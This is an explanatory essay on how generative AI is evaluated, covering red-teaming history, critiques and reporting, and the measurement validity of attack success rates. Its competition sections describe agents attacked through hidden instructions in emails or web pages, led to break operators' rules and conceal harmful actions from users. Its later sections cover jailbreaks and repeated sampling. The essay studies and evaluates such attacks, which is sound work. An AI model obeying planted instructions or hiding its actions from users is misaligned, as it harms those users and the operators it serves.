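# Evaluating generative AI beyond red-teaming: the kinds of evidence a mature practice needs

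## What evaluations of generative AI are asked to show

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video, whereas older kinds of machine learning mostly sorted or scored existing data. Its core is a model, a network whose numerical settings, called weights, a developer has adjusted by training it on very large collections of examples. People usually use the model as part of a system, which also includes the operator's instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, an interface, and tools the model can use, such as web search or a program that runs code. A bank's help desk and a homework tutor can be different systems built on the same model.

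*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) defines evaluation as measuring a system's performance or impact. Evaluation can be exploratory, where someone probes the system to see what turns up, or directed. In directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a risk, turns it into something observable, measures it, and compares the result with a standard such as "fair" or "safe enough". That comparison requires a value judgement, which measurement cannot supply.

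Ordinary software comes with a specification, so a tester can check a payroll program against the tax tables. Nobody can write one for a chatbot that will take any question in any language, and people regularly use these systems in ways their makers did not intend. The outputs also vary, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text and then, in most products, picks one partly by chance. The same request can get a refusal one time and a full answer the next, and a handful of tries will usually miss a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand tries.

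The harm an error does also depends on who receives it. A wrong drug dose does no harm to a pharmacist who spots it, but may do a great deal to a worried parent. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) notes that Air Canada lost a liability case in 2024 over an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot. The claim would have been one more error in a laboratory test, but it became a legal matter because it reached a customer.

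### Five questions and the methods that suit them

People who ask whether a generative system is safe usually mean one of five questions, and they often do not say which. The table lists the questions, using an imagined pharmacy chatbot as the example.

| Question | Method | What an evaluator of the pharmacy chatbot would look at |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system do this? | Benchmark | The share of 500 dosage questions it answers correctly |
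| Will it do this unprompted? | Observation in use | How often it recommends a drug to customers who only asked about opening hours |
| Can someone make it do this? | Red-teaming | Whether a tester posing as a doctor can get help with forging a prescription |
| What happens to the people who use it? | Experiment with people | Whether customers who have the chatbot choose the right medicine more often than customers who do not |
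| Does the developer do what it says? | Audit | Whether the company really ran the checks its safety policy promises |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model faces the same tasks, so their scores can be compared. A high score shows that a model has the ability, at least for tasks like those in the set. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have prompted and equipped it badly. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show what it can do.

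Observation in use means studying records of real conversations, or of the actions a system takes on a user's behalf, and counting what happens when nobody is trying to provoke anything. Before release, an evaluator can only imitate this with realistic tasks, and evidence from past releases can help make them realistic. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) report in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that Google DeepMind's monitoring of earlier models suggested users would ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so its testers paid particular attention to those areas.

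In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to elicit harmful or unwanted behaviour. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), most exercises on generative AI follow four steps: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to bring out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so that developers can fix the faults and test later models. The third step nearly always consists of writing prompts, by hand or automatically.

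Experiments with people measure how an AI system affects its users. Researchers give some participants the system, leave others without it, and compare how the two groups do. An experiment that measures how much the system improves people's performance is called an uplift study. Researchers can also use the same design to look for harms, such as false beliefs or too much reliance on the system.

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, usually using information that is not public. Prompting a model cannot reveal whether its developer ran the tests it said it would run, or what the developer did with the results.

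Problems arise when people treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) compares three evaluations of the danger that AI might help someone create a biological threat. The research institute RAND and the developer OpenAI both recruited human subjects, gave some of them the internet alone and others the internet plus an AI system with which they could exchange multiple messages, and compared what the groups produced. Google DeepMind's evaluators instead worked with experts to write adversarial prompts, sent each one as a single message, and counted how often the model's output was problematic.

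Both designs are reasonable. The experiments with people come closer to the worry that AI lowers the barrier for a would-be attacker, while the prompt test examines the model without the noise of variation between people. But a low count of problematic outputs would not show how far a determined novice could get in a week of conversation, and poor results from novices after a week would not establish what a more skilled prompter could get from the model. The three results therefore can't be treated as measurements of the same "biological risk."

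### Words for judging a result

A few terms, mostly from the measurement theory of the social sciences, make it possible to say what has gone wrong in such cases.

A test's construct is the concept it is meant to measure, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about that concept. A bathroom scale can measure weight accurately, but its reading has poor construct validity as a measure of fitness. Tests of language models often have similar problems. For example, a set of harmful prompts translated from English into Hindi doesn't fully measure harmlessness in Hindi, because many harms are specific to a culture and the translation will miss those that English speakers never thought of.

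External validity is the degree to which a result obtained under test conditions holds in real use. A tent that stays dry under a garden hose, for example, may still leak in a storm. Most AI evaluations, like the hose test, take place in controlled and rather artificial settings.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If a kitchen scale shows 300 grams for a bag of flour and 340 a minute later, the cook should not put much trust in either figure. Some variation is normal when a model's answers depend partly on chance, and a careful evaluator repeats the test to measure it.

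Two results are comparable when the tests behind them are similar enough that a difference in scores reflects a difference in the things tested. If two schools each set and mark their own exam, their average marks don't show which school teaches better. The three biological-threat evaluations can't be compared with one another for the same reason, though each might be sound by itself.

Finally, an evaluation needs a judge to decide whether each output counts as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another model. Google DeepMind's teams used automatic classifiers that imitated human raters, because people could not keep up with the volume of testing. A stricter judge will find more failures in the same outputs, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows who or what judged them.

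### Capability, human interaction, systemic impact

The five questions sort evaluations by what someone wants to know. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues proposed sorting them into three layers, based on how much of the surrounding world the evaluator considers. These layers have become a common way to classify evaluations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labelling, still presents them as the framework for evaluating the safety risks of generative AI.

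The innermost layer, capability, covers the system and its technical parts in isolation. The middle layer, human interaction, covers the people who use the system, what they want from it and how it affects them. The outermost layer, systemic impact, covers effects on the larger structures around the system, such as the labour market, public institutions or the natural environment.

The paper uses misinformation as its example. At the capability layer, a tester measures how likely the system is to state falsehoods. Finding out whether readers believe them requires a study of people, because belief depends on who the reader is, where the text appears and whether the product clearly marks it as machine-made. Whether trust in shared media then declines depends on social norms and on whether a society has institutions that check facts. A model that does badly at the capability layer could cause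 little harm to readers or society, while one that does rather well could still shift what a population believes if it has enough users, since effects too small to detect in one conversation may add up.

This draws on an idea from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a plant by checking each component for ways it could fail and adding up the results. That method works for hazardous materials in a confined process, but it works badly where software and people interact freely, because accidents then arise from the interaction while every part works as designed.

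Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, and the layers overlap. Red-teaming belongs mainly to the capability layer, but an evaluator who records how hard it was for the tester to get the bad output also learns something about human interaction. Benchmarks also belong to the capability layer and experiments with people to the human interaction layer, while observation in use can cover both human interaction and systemic impact. Audits fit less well because they extend beyond the AI system to the organisation that runs it, and the framework's authors treat safety evaluation as one possible part of an audit.

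Of the safety evaluations collected for *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The collection includes only evaluations that the researchers and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, so it describes the field in its early days, and the counts don't measure the quality of the evaluations. Even the capability layer had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of representation harms, in which a system misrepresents or demeans a social group, 60 dealt with text alone, and the researchers found no safety evaluations for video.

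Weidinger and Isaac also suggest that model developers are well placed to test capability, application developers and public authorities to test human interaction, and wider public stakeholders to assess systemic impact, with no party solely responsible for any layer. This division is sensible, but it leaves systemic impact largely to people who often lack the records they need, since the company that runs a system holds most of the data on its use.

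### How red-teaming came into AI policy

The public came to use red-teaming as shorthand for AI safety testing partly for historical reasons, even though evaluators have many questions and methods to choose from.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century. The colour came later, in Cold War simulations that RAND ran for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Micah Zenko, who has written a history of red teams, told The Parallax that the term dates to the 1960s (*Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*). He sees an older precedent in the Catholic Church's Devil's Advocate, whose job was to argue against candidates for sainthood.

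Computer security adopted the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a particular network or building on behalf of its owner. The meaning is fairly settled there, and the team succeeds if it gets in. The definition is fuzzier in AI, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began to use the term for nearly any effort to make a model say something it should not, from private data to stereotypes.

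On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition is broader than the one used in security, because the testing need not involve attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the order. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for such tests within 270 days.

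The order required developers of the most powerful models, provisionally those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, to report their red-team results to the government. Singh and colleagues read it more broadly, as requiring companies to red-team their models. Elsewhere the order called for guidance on benchmarks and audits, and for monitoring after release, but red-teaming was the only method it named for the test results that companies had to report.

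President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The idea remains in other policies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted by the Council in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their measures for adversarial testing. In the United States, NIST's centre for AI testing, CAISI, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks before release, under a process that began in the Biden years, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

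A newer order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also directs them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rules out any mandatory licence and does not use the word red-teaming. The White House completed the scheme in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

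So federal policy shifted its focus from whether someone can make a model misbehave to what a model can do in one field, as measured by a test that outsiders cannot inspect. Neither approach studies the people who use these systems or checks whether developers keep their commitments. Discussing the 2023 order, Feffer and colleagues asked whether red-teaming alone is enough to assess a model's safety and, if not, which other practices are also needed.

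## What red-teaming exercises find and what they miss

Feffer and colleagues asked that question after studying what people had done when they said they were red-teaming. They collected six exercises from public reports and news stories, sorted 104 research papers, and read the comments that companies, campaign groups and private citizens had sent to NIST about the 2023 order. Researchers and practitioners still cite their findings when they discuss what red-teaming can't do.

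### Six early exercises

Five of the exercises each tested a single company's model: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, and Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2. The sixth was a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference. Participants looked for 21 kinds of fault in models from eight developers, according to Singh and colleagues.

Although all the exercises were called red-teaming, they had little in common. Anthropic's testers of Claude 2 looked for national security risks, while most teams had a much broader brief, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some organisations ran a single round of testing, and others used early results to decide what to test next.

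The testers also had very different amounts of time. Two of the companies described red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before release, and specialists usually worked with few limits, while crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. With so little time, testers have good reason to reuse whatever worked before. Some crowdworkers repeatedly probed the same kind of risk because it was easy, so more complicated risks may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues point out that nobody had tried giving a crowd open-ended instructions and much more time.

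Using a model as the tester removes the time limit but creates a different gap in coverage. In the automated exercise on Gopher, a classifier decided which replies were offensive. Its developers had trained it on an existing collection of hostile conversations, so it could only be expected to recognise the kinds of offence found there.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful output. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from its crowdworkers, but nobody published the full cost of an exercise. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a detailed account of a national security risk could help an attacker. Leaving out the risks that a team knowingly skipped is harder to defend. A hospital considering the system needs to know whether anyone tested it on medical questions, and disclosing that wouldn't help an attacker.

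All six exercises found problems, but none stopped a release. The companies proposed fixes, but often described them too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether they had worked. Six cases drawn from news reports are a small sample, and a developer may delay or change a model without telling anyone. Still, Feffer and colleagues offer a plausible reason to expect this result. A team inside the company is unlikely to recommend blocking its employer's product, while an outside team might recommend it but usually lacks the power to block the release.

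The same six cases also contain the best evidence for red-teaming. All the models had already gone through other tests, commonly including automatic toxicity scores, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks. Red-teamers still found harmful behaviour that these more systematic methods "seemed to miss". This can't be confirmed, because companies don't publish all their internal tests, but it still counts against replacing red-teaming with benchmarks alone.

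### Disputed risks and disputed methods

Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 papers by type of risk and by approach. They call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about its definition or severity, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree, as with a model revealing private information. They found 69 papers on dissentive risks, 19 on consentive risks, 14 on both and 2 on neither. They acknowledge that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two.

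In 42 of the papers, researchers used AI to help write test prompts or find errors, while in 20, people did this work by hand. Another 28 focused on a particular weak point, such as a step in the model's training or its handling of less common languages, and 14 used a program that kept altering a prompt until the model failed. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data.

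Feffer and colleagues think the field spent too much effort on disputed risks. An output that offends one reader may be fine in another context, and training a model to avoid such outputs can make it refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a count of papers measures researchers' attention and is little evidence of the amount of harm. Hate speech can also do serious damage even though people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Their argument better supports a practical lesson, which is that a team testing for a disputed harm should define it first. Otherwise, the judge will end up defining it after seeing the outputs.

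In comments to NIST, even companies with red-teaming experience asked for guidance. OpenAI distinguished between testing a model and testing the system around it, and described red-teaming ChatGPT again when its interface changed, even if the model had not.

Companies and campaign groups disagreed about external red-teaming. Google wanted it only where "necessary and technologically feasible", and thought that many of the faults need not become public. Mozilla called for independent testing and for tools to help outside teams do it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, wanted testers who resembled the system's expected users. Many private citizens wrote instead about deepfakes and the use of artists' work as training data without their consent, complaints that prompting a model would not settle.

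### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues thought that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk came close to security theater, which means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The phrase appears in their paper's title, but their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They called existing tests necessary though perhaps insufficient, and accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

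They argue that a developer can get credit for announcing that it has red-teamed a model, however good or bad the work was. The public definitions are so loose that almost any testing qualifies, no standard requires the developer to report what the testers did or found, and the follow-up is often vague.

They saw only public information, so they couldn't show that the private work was poor, and they didn't claim to. But customers and most regulators also see only public information, and they can't tell from a bare announcement whether a company's private testing is excellent.

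Follow-up was also weak for attacks published in research papers. Developers mostly said little, and the faults mostly persisted. In one exception, researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI made this less likely and changed its terms of use, but only after the paper came out, 90 days after the researchers had told the company.

Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to cover at least four things:

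- the resources the exercise used
- whether it succeeded by goals set beforehand
- what the developer did about the findings
- what other evaluations the same model or system has had

They also wrote a bank of questions for planners to answer before, during and after an exercise. The table applies some of these questions to the imagined pharmacy chatbot a week before its launch.

| Phase | Some questions from the bank | Answers for the pharmacy chatbot |
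|---|---|---|
| Before | What exactly are we testing, and with which safeguards? Which fault are we looking for, and why that one? How much risk is acceptable? | The launch version, with its filters on. Advice to exceed the maximum dose of a common painkiller, because an overdose can kill. No case that a second tester can reproduce. |
| During | Who is on the team? How much time do they have, and what access and instructions? | Three pharmacists and five customers, all under 60. Two days, with the same access as the public and a one-page brief. |
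| After | Who sees the findings? What did the exercise cost? Who fixes the faults, and how will anyone know the fix works? | The company publishes the cost and the number of faults, which is four, but not the prompts. Its software supplier adds a filter. Nobody has the job of testing the filter. |

A reader of these answers can see that nobody knows whether the filter works, and that the team left out older customers, who tend to take more medicines. Without the answers, the company could truthfully advertise that pharmacists had tested its chatbot and that it had dealt with every fault they found. Answering the questions doesn't fix either problem. Feffer and colleagues presented the question bank as a starting point and left evaluating it to later research.

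### Red-teaming as a way to discover harms

Microsoft's testers have made the most detailed case for red-teaming. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw eight lessons from this work, the third of which is that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking.

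A benchmark can only measure a harm that somebody has already defined. When a model gains a new ability, such as being more persuasive than earlier chatbots, there may be no test questions for the harm it could do. A red team tries to find that harm, describe it and build the first probes for it, which others can then turn into a benchmark. In one operation, a red team looked at whether a persuasive model could help automate scams. On this view, red-teaming shouldn't be faulted for poor measurements, because its job is to find harms rather than measure them.

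Several of the other lessons explain why a fixed test misses problems. The team starts with the possible harms where people will use the system and works backwards, because the same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. The team also examines the whole product. In one video application, the weakness was an outdated piece of ordinary software, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

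The team built a free tool, PyRIT, that sends prompts in bulk and helps score the replies, but it still depends on people. Models are fairly reliable at detecting hate speech in a reply, but much less reliable at assessing replies about medicine or weapons. The team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for how a chatbot should answer someone in distress.

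Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who mean no harm, which stretches the usual meaning of red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it without trying, and that most safety research overlooks such cases. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, sent each one 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. That is close to measurement, so red-teaming and measurement are less distinct than the third lesson implies.

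The authors acknowledge that testers who find a single harmful output may not know how often it would recur or why it happened. The authors also expect the work never to end, and aim to make attacks more expensive through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

This is a company's account of its own team, and it gives no totals for faults found, faults fixed or products held back. It explains well why a developer should red-team, but it doesn't answer the charge of "security theater" and, if anything, supports it. If red-teaming is a way of discovering harms, a developer that cites it as proof of safety is using it for a purpose its practitioners say it wasn't designed for. Feffer and colleagues disagree with the Microsoft team much less than the word "theater" suggests.

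### Who takes part, and when

Singh and colleagues studied red-teaming from outside the big developers, though one of the two organisations behind their report had helped host the DEF CON event. They interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. One interviewee who worked on responsible AI told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

Interviewees from computer security complained instead that typing prompts into a model is only a small part of red-teaming. Singh and colleagues describe three older families of methods. One is to build the best possible case against the accepted view. Another is to simulate events, for instance by assuming that a plan has already failed and asking why. The third, which includes most red-teaming of generative AI, is to probe a system for weaknesses. A security practitioner told them that his job was to tell clients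 they needed a risk assessment, and had never been to attack models.

The difference affects what a team can find. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives an outdated dosage because nobody at the company is responsible for updating its drug list. A tester who only types prompts may find the wrong dose, and the company will correct it. If the team also talked to the staff, it could learn why the dose was wrong and prevent similar errors.

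Singh and colleagues value public red-teaming events mainly because they teach people how these systems fail. Their main objection is that the public gets to test a system only after a company has built it, and has no say in whether to build it or what it should do.

Feffer and colleagues want published guidelines and more direction from the top. Singh and colleagues disagree, warning that standardisation would weaken a red team, because military red teams are useful precisely when they work outside the usual procedures. A standard could resolve this conflict by covering what a team reports and leaving it free to search however it likes. The four items that Feffer and colleagues ask for are compatible with this approach, since none of them specifies where testers should look.

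In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose that governments help organise public red-teaming, so that testers know the places where people will use a system. They describe three exercises from late 2024. The first, part of NIST's ARIA pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers picked a team from the first exercise's 30 highest scorers. The third, with Singapore's media regulator, tested for bias across nine countries and languages.

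Kennedy and colleagues conclude that most countries could copy the approach. But their paper does not give the number of faults found in any of the three exercises, so a government could not use it to judge whether the public found anything a company's own team would have missed. They do report that the Singapore exercise produced data for building new benchmarks, which fits Microsoft's idea of what red-teaming is for.

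### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The largest recent exercises are competitions with cash prizes. Most test agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions for a user. The security company Gray Swan ran one in the spring of 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Participants tried to make agents break their operators' rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by disclosing a patient's records. An automatic judge ruled on each entry, and experts from government institutes heard appeals.

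In Gray Swan's next big competition, in late 2025, participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful and show no sign of it in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Two other companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, held a ten-day contest in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses that contest.

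| Competition | Participants | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | Over 62,000 successes; every model failed on every target behaviour |
| September 2025 (Bozdemir and colleagues) | 217 active | 11 challenges | About 98% completed the first task and 34% the last |
| Late 2025 (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 | 271,588 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successes, with at least one against every model |

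Successes per attempt are not comparable across the two Gray Swan events because the tasks and scoring differed too much.

In the later competition, participants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The researchers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had worked against weak models rarely succeeded against strong ones.

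Replaying a list of old attacks could not have revealed this, since a developer may already have trained its model to resist them. CAISI makes this argument for competitions in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. CAISI helped with the analysis, so it is not a neutral reviewer, but its point about old attacks is good.

Participant counts can be misleading, though. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The most important findings of a competition with 464 entrants may therefore come from a handful of them, and the results might have been quite different if those few had not taken part.

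The conditions were also artificial. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't do, but they had only one turn to succeed. The researchers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

Competitions also discover less than Microsoft's testers hope to. The organisers decide in advance which harmful action counts in each scenario, and the participants look for ways to bring it about. They may well find new ways to cause a known harm, but because there's no prize for finding a harm that nobody has thought of, they have little reason to look for one.

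Gray Swan has since made the late-2025 contest a regular event. It ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection also co-sponsored a three-week contest on agents as companies deploy them, which it calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. That contest was still running when Reflection published the report in November.

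### Has reporting improved?

The big competitions report more than most early exercises did. Dziemian and colleagues give the prize money, the numbers of people and attempts, the rules for success and the weaknesses of their own design. That covers two of the four items from 2024 fairly well, namely resources and success against goals. They don't report what the developers fixed. They compare the results with a test of the models' scientific knowledge, but not with other safety tests of the same models.

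Access to the evidence is uneven. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own model, and the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 successful attacks on one openly available model. Withholding the rest is a sensible precaution, but it means most outsiders have to take the main results on trust.

Outside the competitions, there's little sign of a common standard. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some teams publish their full instructions to testers, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. The review doesn't measure change over time, so it can't show whether reporting is improving, but the problem from 2024 hasn't gone away.

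The researchers then tested whether the missing instructions matter. They rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, which named different risks in more or less detail. A model playing the attacker followed each version, producing 22,500 attacks on five openly available models. Everything else about the attacker stayed the same.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was slightly lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they left it undefined (18.7%). Both comparisons are unreliable because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

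The evidence on the choice of risk is better because the researchers varied it themselves. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with human testers, who may respond differently from a program. But if the effect is similarly large for them, readers of a red-teaming report that leaves out the instructions can't tell how much of the result came from the model.

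## What a score or a clean result can prove

Changing the attacker's instructions can change the success rate, so the rate is not a property of the model alone. To work out what such numbers measure, some evaluators have turned to the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that can't be observed directly, such as democracy or media bias.

### From a concept to a number

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described four levels that lead from a broad idea to a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted this framework for generative AI in *Position* (2025). The table applies it to "harmful advice" from the imagined pharmacy chatbot.

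| Level | What it contains | Harmful advice from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the word | An overdose, a late trip to hospital, a costly remedy that does nothing, a true warning that scares a patient off a medicine |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition, in terms of things someone can observe | Advice to exceed the maximum dose, to combine two medicines that are dangerous together, or to put off emergency care |
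| Measurement instruments | The tools and rules for scoring | A guide with examples for the pharmacists who rate replies, and a rule that one such fault makes a reply harmful |
| Measurements | The numbers that result | 30 harmful replies in 1,000, or 3% |

Researchers call the step from the first level to the second systematization. Building the instruments is operationalization, and using them on data is application.

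People can dispute the 3% in two ways. A patients' group might object that the definition leaves out useless remedies, which waste sick people's money and time. A pharmacist might accept the definition but notice that the raters missed overdoses when the chatbot gave the amount in teaspoons. Wallach and colleagues call these conceptual and operational debates, and want evaluators to keep them separate. One reason is that a written definition is much easier for patients to criticise than a classifier. If the company never writes a definition, its choices are hidden in rating instructions and code that few outsiders will read.

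Nobody has a true value for "harmful advice" to check the 3% against, so evaluators have to collect indirect evidence of validity. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds. The simplest, face validity, is whether the definition and the scores look reasonable to someone who knows the subject. For content validity, the company would check that its test covers the whole concept and nothing outside it. For convergent validity, it could compare its scores with another measure of the same thing, such as complaints from doctors. An instrument that works in one setting may fail in another, so the company would have to repeat these checks before using its guide in a children's hospital.

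The concept isn't the only thing that needs defining. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe a measurement task as finding the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the pharmacy example, the amount is a percentage and the instances are replies, but the table doesn't give the population. If the 1,000 replies came from a red team, 3% would probably greatly overestimate how often ordinary customers get harmful advice.

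Writing a good definition takes a lot of work, which is one reason evaluators often skip it. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could write a first draft. They had OpenAI's o3, by then an older model, define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. They tried o3 with a single prompt, and also as several copies that reviewed the literature, played a panel of experts, and then drafted and criticised a definition. One human expert per concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results, along with a definition taken from earlier human work.

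The simulated panel did not produce consistently better definitions than the single prompt. For digital empathy, the single prompt's definition scored 4 out of 5 for clarity and the panel's scored 1. For hate-based rhetoric, all three definitions scored 1, including the human one, though its source was not written for the required format. The AI drafts were often inconsistent. One defined a target group by a list of characteristics and then left some of them out of its categories. The panel's main advantage was that it recorded how it reached its definition. Both experts were co-authors of the paper, and nobody tested whether the drafts led to better ratings, so the evidence supports using AI only for a first draft that people then correct.

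### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply the same framework to attack success rates. Their main case is jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request, or changes the system's settings, until the model complies. The success rate in a test is an estimate of a probability, and that probability has no definite value until the evaluator has fixed:

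- the success criteria, meaning which outputs count as the unwanted behaviour
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful things attackers want and how often they want each one
- the conditions, such as how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker knows about the model

They use a medical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the usual one. These figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the treatment better, researchers must also infer that other patients would do similarly well, and defend three-year survival as the right measure when side effects and cost matter too. Now suppose the 65% was measured after two years and the 40% after three. The comparison would be worthless however many patients took part, because the percentages estimate different things.

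Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that a comparison of two success rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The underlying probabilities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a good estimate of its probability (measurement validity).

Jailbreaking research contains close equivalents of the two-year comparison, which no medical journal would accept. In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings that control a model's randomness, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. An older method, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and a scoring program chose the most promising one, while the older method generated only one response.

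Allowing more tries can greatly raise the attack success rate, even when the model and the attack stay the same. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of working on each independent try. The probability that 50 tries all fail is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.08, so if one success in 50 is enough, the attack success rate is about 92%.

This calculation assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of working. If one request in twenty always worked and the rest never did, the success rate would be 5% after one try and still 5% after 50. Real sets of requests fall between these two cases, so nobody can reliably convert a one-try rate into a 50-try rate without data on each request.

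Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 requests on two Llama 2 models, collecting 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Changing the settings therefore helped the attacker mainly when combined with many tries.

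Chouldechova and colleagues then looked at a comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods by Chu and colleagues, which counted a request as successful if any of roughly 50 attempts worked. The best method reached 88% on one Llama 2 model. Chouldechova's team sent the same kind of requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that made outputs very random, and reached 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little. Still, anyone who reports the best of 50 tries for a new attack should show that it beats repeating the plain request 50 times.

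The best of 50 is the relevant figure if an attacker can retry without penalty, but the one-try rate matters more if the operator suspends an account after the first attempt. Problems arise when a report doesn't specify which figure it used, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions were often ambiguous.

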